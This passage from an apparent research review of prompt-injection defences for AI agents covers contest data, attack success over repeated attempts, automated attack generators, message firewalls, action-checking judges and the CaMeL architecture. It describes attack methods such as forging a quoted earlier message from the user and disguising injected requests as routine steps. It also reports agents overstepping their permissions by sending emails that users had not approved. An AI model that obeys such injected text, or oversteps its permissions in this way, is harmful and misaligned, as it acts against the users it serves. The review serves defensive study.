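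Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps of each attempt had succeeded, but they could not see the assistant's reply or the exact name of its email tool. Before the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. The contest therefore tested how both attackers and defenders adapted, which a fixed benchmark cannot do.

Of 208,095 distinct emails, about 29,000 triggered the tool, and about 3,000 of these also escaped detection. Text classifiers caught 60 to 68 per cent of attacks. The judge caught 99.4 per cent, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it as to beat the text classifiers. Emails that escaped detection triggered the tool much less often than those the defences caught. An attacker who disguises an instruction to get it past the classifier may make it too vague for the agent to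 follow, so a classifier can help even when it misses the attack. Combining the defences reduced attackers' success further.

When the organisers later replayed the emails against other models, the attacks succeeded in 58 per cent of cases against GPT-4o, 47 per cent against GPT-5 Mini and 32 per cent against Meta's SecAlign model. Meta had reported a 2 per cent success rate against SecAlign on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent by searching for a new attack in each scenario. Tasks and settings differed, but the main difference is how much effort went into the attacks.

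One successful adaptive attack proves that a defence can be broken. It doesn't show how often attackers will break the defence in use, which depends on who attacks, how many attempts they get and what they learn from each. A failed attack is weaker evidence. Nasr and colleagues write that a defence evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Success over repeated attempts

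Model developers now publish some of their own results in system cards, the reports released with new models. The useful ones show how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the rate was 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes these figures to a benchmark of very strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, while both VentureBeat and Narisetty et al. attribute them to tests in coding environments.

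If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the success rate would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because attackers break some scenarios quickly and others hardly ever. The curve flattens well before certainty, although Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure probability as climbing "toward certainty under repetition". Failure in 63 per cent of scenarios after a hundred attempts is still far too high for a payment system.

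Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5 per cent of cases against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8 per cent against GPT-5.5.

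Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with its competitors', so an independent replication would be useful. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more credible than the exact lead over other companies, because a developer that uses the same benchmark on every release may end up tailoring its training to that benchmark. The figures for Opus 4.5 may also come from a different set of attacks, so the drop from 4.7 to 0.2 per cent does not measure a year's progress.

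Results also vary with the agent's task. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts in a coding environment, and that Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09 per cent. In a browser, the success rate before safeguards was about 31 per cent, based on attacks by professional testers in 129 web environments. A customer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model browse the web.

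The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent. It is still a large improvement and shows that trained resistance can advance, but attacks of a kind the testers did not try might succeed.

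According to figures relayed by SuperAlign, when the earlier Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate rose from 17.8 per cent after one attempt to 78.6 per cent after 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

OpenAI has published less data of this kind. VentureBeat found that the GPT-5.2 system card gave scores on injection benchmarks but no rates by type of task or number of attempts. The best available figures on repeated attempts against OpenAI's later models therefore come from Anthropic. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as conceding that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

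### When more training attacks did not help

Developers improve trained resistance by attacking their own model with automated tools, keeping the attacks that work and training the model on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found cases where a larger collection of attacks did not produce a safer agent.

The attack tools RL-Hammer and PISmith each train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its text hijacks the target. In a comparison against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. *PISmith* (2026) reports that more varied training data raised the tool's single-attempt success rate from 87 to 99 per cent on benchmarks without tools.

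The researchers trained two small models on each collection, either by having them copy correct actions or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They then tested the agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither collection contained. Two attacks revised their text over about 250 attempts. For each agent, the table gives the percentage success rate of the most successful attack and, in brackets, the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9 per cent of ordinary tasks and Llama-8B 40.2 per cent.

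| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 (54.6) | 47.5 (60.8) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0 (49.5) | 12.5 (53.6) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 (29.9) | 27.5 (25.8) |
| Llama-8B, copying | 15.0 (15.5) | 20.0 (16.5) |

The larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The others come to one or two tasks out of 40, which chance could easily explain. The more vulnerable Qwen agent was also more useful, and it may have been more vulnerable partly because it gave up less often. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against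 an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Since both agents had been trained, the study does not show that training made either one easier to hijack.

It does call into question the habit of counting attacks. He and colleagues suspect that the tools find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then keep rewording it, because another variation earns the same reward as a new idea. Both tools have a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

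To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and then reduced the descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies. Another model rated how well the dictionary explained attacks from a separate set, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer the score levelled off early, at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward

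*r* = success × (1 − *E*),

where success is 1 if the text hijacks the agent and 0 if not, and *E* measures how well the existing dictionary explains the attack. A working attack of a familiar kind earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

Adaptive attacks succeeded against agents trained with the full PIPETTE method in 0 to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, across three models. Zorz reports that the hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95 per cent against 61.86. The method changed the defensive training as well as the attacks, so the variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement. The attacker in these tests was another 4-billion-parameter model, much weaker than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that Nasr and colleagues used for their search, and a stronger attacker might well succeed more often.

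### The case for keeping classifiers

Classifiers can still be worth using despite these results. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors useful, though limited, because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. Many attackers reuse public texts, so a company that blocks those has fewer incidents to handle. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that even some classifiers that performed poorly on unfamiliar attacks needed so few resources to run and retrain that a developer could keep updating them with new examples.

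A classifier also increases the number of queries an attack needs. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and between 21 and 46 with a classifier. That increase is trivial for an automated program, but it matters more to an attacker who has to send a separate email for each attempt and gets no reply when one fails.

Failed attempts can warn the defender too. A run of similar flagged emails may reveal an attack before it succeeds, which gives the company time to block the sender or suspend the agent's access to payments. Going by the figures for repeated attempts against Opus 4.5, an attacker stopped after one attempt would succeed in 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for an attacker who could make a hundred.

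This protection depends on the attacker having to practise on the company's own system. Prompt Guard's weights are public, so he can test his text against a private copy, and he can rent many of the models that agents use. The first email he sends the company may therefore already work.

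## Experiments on content constraints: limiting and judging what a message asks

Attackers get past classifiers by rewording their messages. Designers can avoid this problem by limiting what a message can express. Instead of free text, they allow only actions from a closed list, typed values such as dates and prices, and references to known items. Alternatively, they can allow free text and have a second model judge whether the request fits the user's task. Unlike A-VIP's checks on shopping carts, neither approach needs a record of the true facts.

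### A closed language for each task

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) restricts the language that a personal assistant and the agents of outside companies can use with each other. The assistant can read the user's calendar, finances and health records, and can send email. To book a holiday, it has to negotiate with a travel company's agent, which may try to sell the user more than he needs or learn more about him than the booking requires. Nobody can plan this conversation in advance, because each step depends on the other side's reply.

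Their language converter firewall rewrites every incoming message as a set of fields. The language for a task is

*L* = (*K*, *V*, *T*),

where *K* is the set of permitted field names, *V* lists the valid values of each field where a list is possible, and *T* gives the data type where it is not. In the travel language, a room type must come from a short list, a star rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and a stay must consist of two valid dates. There is no field for general remarks. The rewriting takes three steps:

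1. A language model reads the message and fills in the fields.
2. Ordinary code deletes every field that is not in *K* and every value that is not on its list or has the wrong type.
3. The code replaces names that nobody can list in advance, such as those of hotels, with labels such as "hotel_1". It restores the names in the assistant's replies.

In the worked example, a travel agent writes enthusiastically about two hotels in Berlin for 15 to 18 March. The Marriott has four stars and costs 145 euros a night with breakfast, and the Hampton Inn has three stars and costs 89 euros. The agent adds that it noticed the user works in tech. It asks for his employer's name, because company rates could save 15 to 20 per cent, and for his usual travel budget.

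The model turns all of this into fields, including a request for the employer's name, a note about company rates and the promised savings. The code deletes these three because the travel language does not include them. It keeps the dates, stars, prices and breakfast. It also keeps the question about the budget, since a travel agent may legitimately need the answer, but reduces it to a "yes" in a field for budget confirmation. The assistant receives two offers, labeled hotel_1 and hotel_2, without the enthusiastic wording. Because these labels replace the hotels' names, an instruction injected into a name would not reach the assistant.

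Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that security does not depend on the model in the first step, because the code catches its errors. The code does catch text in the wrong place, but not a wrong value. If a manipulated model writes 45 euros instead of 145, the code accepts 45 as a valid number.

A second firewall limits what the assistant can give away. Before the assistant reads the user's records, this firewall reduces a home address to "Paris area" and ages to "adult" or "child", and removes passport numbers. The firewall never receives messages from outside, so an outside agent cannot manipulate it.

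### What the firewalls stopped

The researchers tested both firewalls on ConVerse, a benchmark of 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. Privacy attacks try to extract personal information, while security attacks try to override the user's preferences or cause unauthorised actions, such as deleting existing plans. GPT-5 judged the outcomes against written criteria. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a GPT-5 assistant planning travel.

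| Firewalls | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 55.3 |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| Language converter only | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| Both | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The language converter provides nearly all the protection against security attacks, and the difference between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent is within the margin of error. Across all three domains, the two firewalls together reduced GPT-5's rates from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent for privacy and from 60.4 to 3.4 per cent for security. A language model wrote the rules from conversations with only two user profiles per domain, but in the travel domain they protected two other profiles almost as well.

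The assistant remained useful with the firewalls in place. GPT-5's plans were rated slightly higher than without them, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to read. Under privacy attack, however, the firewalls reduced the share of required items that its plans covered from 96.6 to 91.5 per cent across the three domains, though coverage rose with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The attacking agents could change their approach over several turns, but the study reports no attacker who knew the permitted fields and worked within them. About three quarters of the remaining security failures involved offers that were valid in form but served the seller, mostly insurance or add-ons that the user did not need. These offers suggest what such an attacker would do. The other failures were the assistant's own mistakes. In one, the user asked it to tell his manager that he was unavailable, and it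 also sent her the details of his holiday.

False facts also pass, because a merchant can put an invented rating or price in the proper field, as Selection Whisper did with false claims about stock. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that their firewall may make this fraud easier, since a false offer arrives without the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. They suggest comparing prices with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as 30 euros for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

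### Judging whether an instruction serves the user

Task Shield, which Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Task Shield*, leaves the language of messages unrestricted. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's request, the agent's plans and the results of its tools. It then scores how much each instruction contributes to what the user asked for. For an instruction *e* and the user's tasks *t*, the total is

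*C*(*e*) = Σₜ *c*(*e*, *t*),

where each *c* lies between 0 and 1. If the user wants to book a meeting room, a call that looks up free rooms scores high even though it books nothing. An instruction with a total of zero counts as misaligned. Task Shield then blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals. If the misaligned instruction is in a tool result, the agent receives the result with a warning attached.

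On AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the standard injection against GPT-4o from 47.7 to 2.1 per cent. The agent completed 69.8 per cent of user tasks under attack, compared with 50.1 per cent without the defence. Repeating the user's request, which takes much less computation, still let 27.8 per cent of attacks through. Each case ran only once, and all the attacks were static.

The scoring model reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to manipulate both it and the agent. The threshold makes this easier, because the injected request only has to appear to contribute something to the user's task. Presenting the request as a routine step, which got past classifiers in the Nasr study, could also help here. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield is open to adaptive attacks because it relies on language models.

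Some requests also give the judge little basis for a decision. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete his to-do list, which contains paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. If an attacker can add an item to the list, carrying out that item also contributes to the user's stated goal.

### A judge that never reads the web page

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, keep the attacker's text away from the judge. Their checker receives the system prompt, the user's request, the tool call that the agent proposes, and a cleaned history of earlier calls with a short summary or status for each. It does not receive the web pages or emails themselves. It asks three questions about the call:

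- Suitability: does the system prompt allow this assistant to use the tool?
- Taint: does the call serve the user's request, or does it introduce a new goal?
- Integrity: do the details, such as the recipient of an email, match what the user specified or the history established?

When a call fails the check, the checker sends the agent comments on which rule the call broke and what the agent may still do. The agent then writes a new call from the user's request, the cleaned history and these comments. The new call runs without a second check, which is a risk, but the agent writes it without the raw outside text, the most direct source of the attack.

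With GPT-4o as the agent and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, AgentVisor cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard injection from 45.1 to 0.7 per cent. The agent completed 85 per cent of ordinary tasks with or without the checker. Six other injections on AgentDojo succeeded in under 4 per cent of cases even without a defence, so they are a weak test of AgentVisor. Injections typed in by the user succeeded in between 83 and 97 per cent of cases without AgentVisor and in none with it.

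With the taint question removed, 13.3 per cent of indirect injections succeeded, and with the integrity question removed, 8.9 per cent did. Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7 per cent of user tasks when it could revise blocked calls, but only 13.3 per cent when it could not. When there was no attack, tasks took about 1.4 times as long with the checker as without it.

Ying and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks in which the injected text included an instruction for the defence to ignore its security check. None succeeded. The test is narrow because text on a web page does not reach this checker directly. A stronger attacker would try to influence the history summaries or the details of the proposed call, or choose an action that fits the user's request.

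A judge that reads no outside content also lacks facts that some decisions require. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in his inbox. His request contains no account number, so the judge can confirm that he asked for a payment but not that the account is correct. AlignmentCheck missed most of the forged facts in tests by Choi and colleagues for a related reason. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 41 defence papers in their survey rely on language models to judge whether an action matches the user's intent, while 9 rely on people. They list the reliability of model judges as an open problem.

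### Five questions about a request

Suppose an email asks an agent to refund a traveller's expenses and says that the department head has approved the request. The refund is proper only if she has approved it, but the email's wording is the same either way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this example to argue that the usual view of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, misses the harder cases. An agent that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals.

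They propose contextual integrity instead, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may pass from a family doctor to a specialist, for instance, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to any action an agent might take. Five parameters describe each case:

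- the sender, who originated the request;
- the receiver, who gets the result of the action;
- the subject, whose data or interests the action affects;
- the information type, meaning the data or action that the request concerns;
- the transmission principle, the condition or authority under which the action may go ahead, such as the user's consent.

Many familiar attacks supply a false value for one of these parameters. An attacker who imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and one who tells the agent to ignore earlier prompts claims an authority they lack. An attacker can also argue about the norm without falsifying any parameter, for example by warning that the user will lose an important client unless the agent replies at once.

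### Emails that differ in one clause

To test how defences handle false claims of authority, the researchers used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair have the same body except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft agreement. In the first version, the department says company rules have already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while in the second it says only that an automated reply would be fine.

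Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 had to distinguish the two kinds using only the emails. Their AUCs were 0.43 and 0.59, respectively, where guessing would give 0.5. Prompt Guard therefore rated the neutral email as more suspicious than the other kind somewhat more often than not.

This is a fair test of the two products, because developers do run such classifiers on incoming text alone, but it is weaker evidence about classifiers in general. The instructions for generating the emails forbade the phrases that injection classifiers learn to detect, so poor scores were likely. A classifier trained on similar pairs might learn to find the distinguishing clause, which is in the text, but it would then also flag every email that truthfully mentions an approval.

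A classifier that reads only the email cannot determine whether the assistant should reply, because that depends on what the user has asked for. A checker that also received the user's request would make for a fairer comparison, but this part of the study did not test one.

The next experiment did include the user's request. Some users asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent no email, while others authorised replies. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with Meta's SecAlign version of Llama. The table shows how often each assistant sent an email, as a percentage.

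| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

SecAlign sent unauthorised emails much more often than the model it came from. The researchers suggest this was because its training covered obvious injections and a simpler rule for outside content, but they did not test this explanation. The false claim added only three or four percentage points to the failure rate. Both models failed mostly by replying when the user had asked for a summary, with or without the false claim. The system prompt's instruction to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first, probably contributed.

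Training also affected how well the models reported attacks. Neither model sent an email in response to 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject contest. When asked to warn about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6 per cent. A model trained to ignore injected text may also fail to tell the user about it.

### A forged reply from the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to the original emails in only one of 150 scenarios (0.67 per cent) where the user had not authorised any reply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the same model revise the emails. This attacker had the assistant's system prompt, and after each attempt a judge reported whether the assistant had treated the claimed permission as the user's own words or as a stranger's assertion. Given three separate series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded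 in 96.7 per cent of scenarios.

Most commonly, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it below the new email, as mail programs do in a reply. In the forged message, the user mentions in passing that his assistant handles such confirmations. The assistant had identified the original claim as a prompt injection, but it accepted the forged quotation as an instruction from the user. If the assistant still hesitated, the attacker narrowed the permission to exactly the requested action or added a missing detail to the same quotation.

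Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4 per cent of cases. The best emails also worked on models the attacker had not revised them for, with success rates of 63.3 per cent on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Any call to the email tool counted as a success, even if the reply was harmless, so the 96.7 per cent measures unauthorised sending, not data theft.

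The assistant also had no outside check. A checker like AgentVisor's would compare the call with the user's request for a summary and should reject it, whatever the quoted message claimed. This would be harder if the user had instead asked the assistant to handle anything routine.

In a variant, the attacker had to rely on arguments, such as the harm that silence would cause, and could not invent permissions. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79 per cent of cases on GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat the 79 per cent figure as a rough indication.

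### When one permission covers two requests

Even when nobody is trying to deceive them, agents can overstep their permissions by treating approval for one request as approval for another. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked for two things: an internal action that the user had authorised, such as opening a ticket, and a message to the outsider that the user had not approved, such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent.

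When the user said that messages to outsiders needed his approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2. An action gate could enforce the same rule in code by holding any email to an address outside the company, which would also stop the remaining 12 per cent.

Models also complied with fewer out-of-scope requests after seeing examples of permitted ones. In 300 conversations, a user let a colleague request one kind of action, and the colleague asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9 per cent of cases when this was the colleague's first request, but in 7.0 per cent after a series of legitimate ones. The rate fell less for GPT-5.4, from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent, and for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2 to 24.2 per cent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who took part in the early exchanges could use them to make a later,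 larger request look normal.

### Is complete prevention impossible?

From these results, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. For any action the agent would refuse, an attacker can invent a circumstance that would justify it, such as a manager's approval. If the agent believes such claims, it will obey some liars, but if it rejects them, it will also refuse people who are telling the truth. The same applies to arguments about the user's interests, since a claim that a client has been waiting since Monday may be true.

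An appendix gives the argument a precise form. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which action *a* is appropriate and *w*⁻ one in which an attacker has faked the same appearance. The agent observes *o* in both. If π(*o*, *a*) is the probability that it acts, then

π(*o*, *a*) + (1 − π(*o*, *a*)) = 1,

where the first term is the chance of carrying out the attack in *w*⁻ and the second the chance of blocking the proper action in *w*⁺. At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. The algebra is trivial, and everything depends on whether the two situations really look the same to the agent.

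A trusted record can make the two cases look different. In the forged quotation example, if the user really wrote the earlier message, his mail server should have a copy among his sent emails, and ordinary code can look for it. The department head's approval may likewise be recorded in an expense system that the traveller cannot edit. Once the agent has the result of such a check, its observations in the two cases differ, so the theorem no longer applies to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, but add that each method of verification covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new claims.

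That reply is less worrying for an agent with a narrow job. When an email arrives, a payments agent only needs to verify the few facts that would justify a payment, and it can refuse to act on anything else. The reply is more worrying for a general assistant that people expect to respond sensibly to whatever arrives.

Asking users also works when they know the answer, such as whether they wrote a message attributed to them. It works less well if they have to find out whether someone else gave approval, or if they confirm requests without reading them. Frequent questions also remove much of the benefit of delegation. The claimed impossibility concerns fully autonomous agents, so it does not show that an agent allowed to stop and ask must be vulnerable to prompt injection.

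Nor does the theorem treat one error as worse than the other. Suppose a claim that nobody can check is false with probability *q*, that acting on a false claim costs *A*, and that refusing a true one costs *B*. Acting is cheaper on average when

*qA* < (1 − *q*)*B*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *q* is 1 per cent and a refusal costs 20 euros in delay. If the action is a payment of 5,000 euros, the expected loss is 50 euros from acting on the claim and 19.80 euros from refusing, so the agent should refuse. If the action is an acknowledgement that would do 5 euros of damage when sent in error, the agent should send it. A designer can therefore accept many needless refusals for dangerous actions but almost none for trivial ones.

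### When a task needs open-ended text

Closed languages suit travel, property and insurance because buyers and sellers there exchange mostly prices, dates and standard options. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect these languages to work less well for writing code, solving general problems or collaborating on open-ended projects, where more of the content would have to be free text. Their firewall would replace that text with labels. This is enough for booking a hotel, since an assistant can book "hotel_1" without its name, but an assistant could not answer a customer's complaint if it received only the label "complaint_1".

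Even in travel, a closed language discards information that its designers did not foresee. Suppose a hotel warns that its lift will be out of order during the stay, and one traveller uses a wheelchair. If the language has no field for the warning, the code deletes it and the assistant books the room. Developers can add a field once they learn of the problem, but every free-text field gives injected instructions a way past the firewall again. Labels also prevent the assistant from using what it knows about a particular hotel, including a bad reputation.

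Judges that compare actions with the user's request avoid this loss when the request determines what the agent should do. Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI benchmark to test tasks where it does not, and the agent has to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file or a conditional instruction. None of the eight defences they tried combined strong security with high usefulness and low delay. Some that control the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

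A designer can also apply different limits to different parts of a message. The payments agent could accept an order only if the supplier is in the register and the amount matches the purchase order, while the supplier's explanatory letter goes to a person or to a model that cannot make payments. The letter keeps its full wording, but nothing in it can change the account. This works only if someone can specify in advance which values the action depends on. A user who asks an agent to read a long email discussion and do whatever it requires has not specified them.

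## Benchmarks of architectures that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Many requests determine in advance what an agent has to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The request determines both actions, reading the calendar and sending an email, as well as the recipient. The assistant can commit to these steps before it opens the calendar, so an instruction injected into a calendar entry cannot add another.

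In several architectures, one model plans the work from the user's request and other trusted input, while emails, web pages and documents go only to components that cannot choose actions. Researchers have tested these designs mainly on AgentDojo, using attacks fixed in advance.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them. If the privileged model must not see a piece of text, the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1.

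Suppose a user wants a summary of his latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2. The privileged model directs the whole task without reading the email or the summary.

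The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model only if code can verify that the answer is harmless. For example, the quarantined model may have to choose from a fixed set of categories, which serves as a closed vocabulary between the two parts of the assistant.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. He also described an attack that needs no tools, in which injected text makes the quarantined model encode private data in its answer and persuade the user to paste the result into the attacker's website.

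### CaMeL turns the request into a program

A 2025 paper from Google DeepMind found another gap in the pattern, which Willison (2025) explains with the paper's own example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document there. But the quarantined model takes the address from the notes, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different address and receive the document without changing the plan.

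CaMeL, the system that the paper introduces, addresses this by recording where each value came from:

1. The privileged model, or planner, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. It sees the request but none of the data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program step by step.
3. When a step has to extract something from free text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
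4. The interpreter attaches provenance labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to the values. They record a value's sources and who may read it, and the interpreter tracks which values derive from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the call's arguments with the policy for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The table follows Bob's document through such a program, assuming that an attacker has written in the notes.

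| Step | Source of the result | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The notes | Nothing, because the planner never reads them |
| Extract Bob's address | The notes | The address |
| Extract the document's name | The notes | The name |
| Fetch the document | The user's files, using a name from the notes | Which document the program fetches |
| Send the document to the address | No new value | Nothing, if the policy rejects the recipient |

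The attacker's address has the right format, so the quarantined model's answer is valid. The email tool's policy stops the attack. If the policy allows only recipients the user already trusts, the interpreter holds the email and prompts the user about the unfamiliar address.

The same address would pass if the policy trusted the meeting notes, which might seem reasonable when only colleagues can edit them. It would also pass if the attacker were already one of the user's trusted contacts, or if the user approved it without looking. A false document name may be harder to catch, because if the attacker names another file that Bob is allowed to read, a policy based on recipients and readers would allow it to be sent, and Bob would receive the wrong document.

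CaMeL's strongest guarantee is that text the agent reads cannot add a tool call to the program. Whether an attacker can supply the values in those calls depends on the policies written for each tool. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain these policies, and that people who face constant approval requests may start approving everything. In tests by Choi and colleagues, attacks using forged facts succeeded almost as often with CaMeL's ordinary policies as without them.

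The separation also benefits privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be enough for the extraction. In that case, the company that provides the planner never sees the user's emails or files.

### What it costs to plan ahead

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. Other researchers have measured much larger losses of utility. The strict version that Choi and colleagues tested completed fewer than half as many tasks as their undefended agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a utility of 31.0 per cent for CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and another benchmark, AgentDyn. In the same tests, CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks and took 26.6 seconds per run.

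*Agent-Sentry* presents a rival to CaMeL that scored 95.1 per cent for utility, blocked 94.3 per cent of attacks and took 4.3 seconds. Developers usually know how to get the best out of their own system and have less reason to tune a competitor's. The tests also used different tasks and settings. CaMeL's security against ready-made injections was consistent across them, but its usefulness clearly depends on how researchers set it up.

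CaMeL's results depend partly on tool documentation. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that reads the output before the output exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit this structure and that it had to be added to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's developers had also done. The paper describes this as a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools.

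Planning ahead is harder when an agent works by clicking and typing on a screen, because the plan must be written before the screens appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches for many possibilities. An average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's output. An attacker who misleads that model could choose which branch the program takes but could not add a new one.

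Labels on values also don't cover everything an outsider can observe. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists side channels and combinations of individually permitted flows among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses. For example, if a program visits a web page once for every unread email, the page's owner can count the emails, though no visit contains private data. The agent in Dongol's example, which sends a 1 or a 0 depending on private notes, leaks information in a similar way. The strict version of CaMeL extends the labels to such indirect influence, which probably explains much of its loss of usefulness.

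### Labels that spread through the context

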